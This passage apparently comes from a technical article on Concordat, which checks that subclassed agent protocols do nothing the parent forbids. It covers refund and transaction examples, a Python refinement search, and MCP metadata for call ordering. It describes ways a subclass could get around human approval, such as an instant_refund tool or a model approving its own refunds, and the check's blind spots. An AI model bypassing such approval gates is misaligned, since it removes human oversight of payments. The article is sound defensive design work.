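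Suppose a company has an approved refund agent and another team wants to add a feature to it. In Concordat, the team would write a subclass, a new class that inherits everything in the old one and can add to it or change it. Sikaroudi uses this parent as an example:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity (true) | verified |
| start | verify_identity (false) | denied |
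| verified | propose_refund | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | approve_refund (a person approves) | refunded |
| awaiting_approval | approve_refund (a person rejects) | denied |

The final states are *refunded* and *denied*. The subclass `FastRefundAgent` adds a tool, `instant_refund`, which leads straight from *start* to *refunded*. Ordinary Python would accept this class, but Concordat rejects it when the program defines it.

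Concordat's test compares the child's runs with the parent's. In every run of the child, the calls that the parent also has must form, in order, a sequence that the parent allows. Whenever the child enters a state that the parent also has, the parent must be able to be in that state at that point. The child's final states must all be final states of the parent.

A child can have infinitely many runs, so Concordat doesn't go through them one by one. It explores pairs (*q*, *K*), where *q* is the child's current state and *K* is the set of states that the parent could be in after the same calls:

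```python
def safely_extends(child, parent):
    if not child.final <= parent.final:        # <= means "is a subset of"
        return False
    todo, seen = [(child.start, {parent.start})], []
    while todo:
        q, K = todo.pop(0)
        if (q, K) in seen:
            continue
        seen.append((q, K))
        for call, q2 in child.transitions(q):
            if call in parent.calls:
                K2 = parent.after(K, call)     # every state the call can lead to
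                if not K2:
                    return False               # the parent forbids this call here
            else:
                K2 = K                         # a new call: the parent stays put
            if q2 in parent.states:
                if q2 not in K2:
                    return False               # the parent can't be in this state
                K2 = {q2}
            todo.append((q2, K2))
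    return True
```

Both protocols are finite, so there are only finitely many pairs and the search ends. For `FastRefundAgent`, it starts from (*start*, {*start*}) and fails at the first step:

| Child's call | Child's next state | Parent's possible states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | verified | verified, denied | continue with {verified} |
| verify_identity | denied | verified, denied | continue with {denied} |
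| instant_refund | refunded | start | reject |

The parent has no `instant_refund`, so it is still in *start* when the child is declared to be in *refunded*. The error message shows the offending call and the three calls that take the parent to *refunded*.

A subclass can insert a fraud check and still pass. Suppose `check_fraud` leads from *verified* to a new state, *screened*, and `propose_refund` is legal only in *screened*. After the fraud check, the pair is (*screened*, {*verified*}). The parent allows `propose_refund` in *verified*, and the call takes both protocols to *awaiting_approval*.

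Concordat also requires that a step reserved for a person in the parent remain so in the child. Otherwise, a subclass could turn `approve_refund` into an ordinary tool, and the model could approve its own refunds even though the sequence of calls looked the same.

The test misses some errors because it compares calls but not their results. Suppose a subclass sends both outcomes of `verify_identity` to one new state, *checked*, and allows `propose_refund` there. After the same call, the parent could be in either *verified* or *denied*. Because *verified* allows `propose_refund`, the search continues and accepts the subclass, even though a refund request from a customer who failed the identity check can now reach the approver.

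The test also covers only the protocol, not what the tools do. If `instant_refund` paid the customer but left the agent in *start*, the search would accept it, because a new call that changes no state can't put the child in a state the parent couldn't be in. The developer therefore has to control which tools can move money, for example by giving the payment password only to the tool that runs after approval.

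This kind of check could also constrain a model that writes protocols. Sikaroudi cites Syntropy, a 2026 system by Li, Hou and Yoshida that uses multiparty session types to constrain a language model as it writes refinements of a protocol.

### Which choices must remain

Concordat's check ensures that the child does nothing the parent forbids, but not that the child can still do everything the parent could. Session subtyping, which Gay and Hole described in 2005, defines when one program can replace another without causing errors in the programs that communicate with it. At each point in the conversation, a new server must accept every request that the old one accepted, and it may send only replies that the old one could have sent.

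The two tests can give opposite answers. Consider some changes to the transaction service, with *ended* as its only final state:

| Change in the new version | Concordat's check | Session subtyping |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer offers `rollback` | accepts | rejects |
| It adds `savepoint`, which is legal in *active* and stays there | accepts | accepts |
| It allows `commit` in *idle*, which ends the transaction | rejects | accepts |
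| A `commit` may lead to *unknown*, and `status` from there to *ended* or back to *active* | rejects | rejects |

Removing `rollback` leaves only runs that the old service allowed, so Concordat accepts the change. But a scaffold whose clean-up code calls `rollback` would stop working, and session subtyping detects this.

In the third row, session subtyping assumes that existing clients keep to the old protocol and will never try to commit in *idle*, so the extra option can't harm them. A language model doesn't keep to the old protocol and may choose any tool on its list, so for this kind of caller the extra option removes a restriction. Concordat's check therefore suits changes to what a model may do, and session subtyping suits changes to a service that other programs rely on. A tool server with both kinds of caller needs to pass both checks. Agenra similarly makes two checks on a policy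 change, one for lost sequences and one for newly allowed ones.

The last row shows the repair for a commit that gets no answer. Session subtyping rejects the repair because existing clients have no code for the new reply. Concordat rejects it because the parent is always in *ended* after a `commit`, while the child can return to *active*. The new protocol is still better, because the old one omitted a case that occurs. A refinement check treats the parent as correct, so a developer has to fix a mistake in the parent itself and then recheck its subclasses.

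Sikaroudi's check also matches states by name. If a subclass renames *refunded* to *paid* and changes nothing else, Concordat rejects the subclass, because *paid* is not one of the parent's final states.

### What MCP can publish

If a tool's author knows its protocol, the obvious place to publish it is in the tool's definition, where every scaffold could read it. The Model Context Protocol has several features that come close to this.

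MCP had sessions until July 2026. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) still lists them as a feature because it covers the November 2025 version. That version also let a server notify its clients when its list of tools changed, so the server could convey the order of calls by updating the list after each step. Without sessions, the list can't reflect how far one conversation has progressed, but it can still change for other reasons, such as the operator installing a new version of the server.

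Tool annotations are a second feature. In the 2025 versions, a server could attach four hints to a tool:

| Hint | Meaning | Use in enforcing a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | the gate may allow it in more states |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite something | the scaffold may ask for approval first |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | the scaffold may retry after a timeout |
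| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside systems | the scaffold may treat its results with suspicion |

Each hint describes a single tool and cannot refer to another tool or to a state, so hints cannot express a rule such as "authenticate before query". Under the standard, clients were also supposed to trust the hints only if they trusted the server, because a malicious server could label a deletion as read-only.

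A third feature, elicitation, lets a server ask the user for input while a tool is running. A `commit` tool could use it to show the pending changes and ask whether to make them permanent. The answer would come from the user through the client software, not from the model. The tool would then enforce "approve before commit" internally, but it would not publish the rule for other software to read.

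MCP therefore has no standard field in which a server can declare the order of its calls. It does allow additional metadata in a field called `_meta`, so a server and a scaffold could agree on a format of their own. For `commit`, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "commit",
  "description": "Make the changes in a transaction permanent",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "transaction_id": { "type": "string" } },
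    "required": ["transaction_id"]
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/protocol": {
      "handle": "transaction_id",
      "when": ["active"],
      "then": ["ended", "unknown"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `handle` entry makes the gate keep a separate state machine for each transaction. A scaffold that supported the format could build its table from these entries and refuse an early `commit` without contacting the server. Other scaffolds would ignore the entries, and a gate's record can be out of date, so the server would still have to check each call itself.

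Standards for communication between agents keep more state. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols, and all the agent-to-agent protocols among them preserve session state. This lets two agents continue a conversation, but it doesn't specify which messages are legal next. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), developed by Google, comes closest to providing a way to specify this. According to Kang and Diponegoro, its May 2026 version allows extensions that define new state machines. The four official examples they list cover other things, such as timestamps and tracing, so a developer who wanted to publish an order of calls would have to write the extension and then persuade others to support it.
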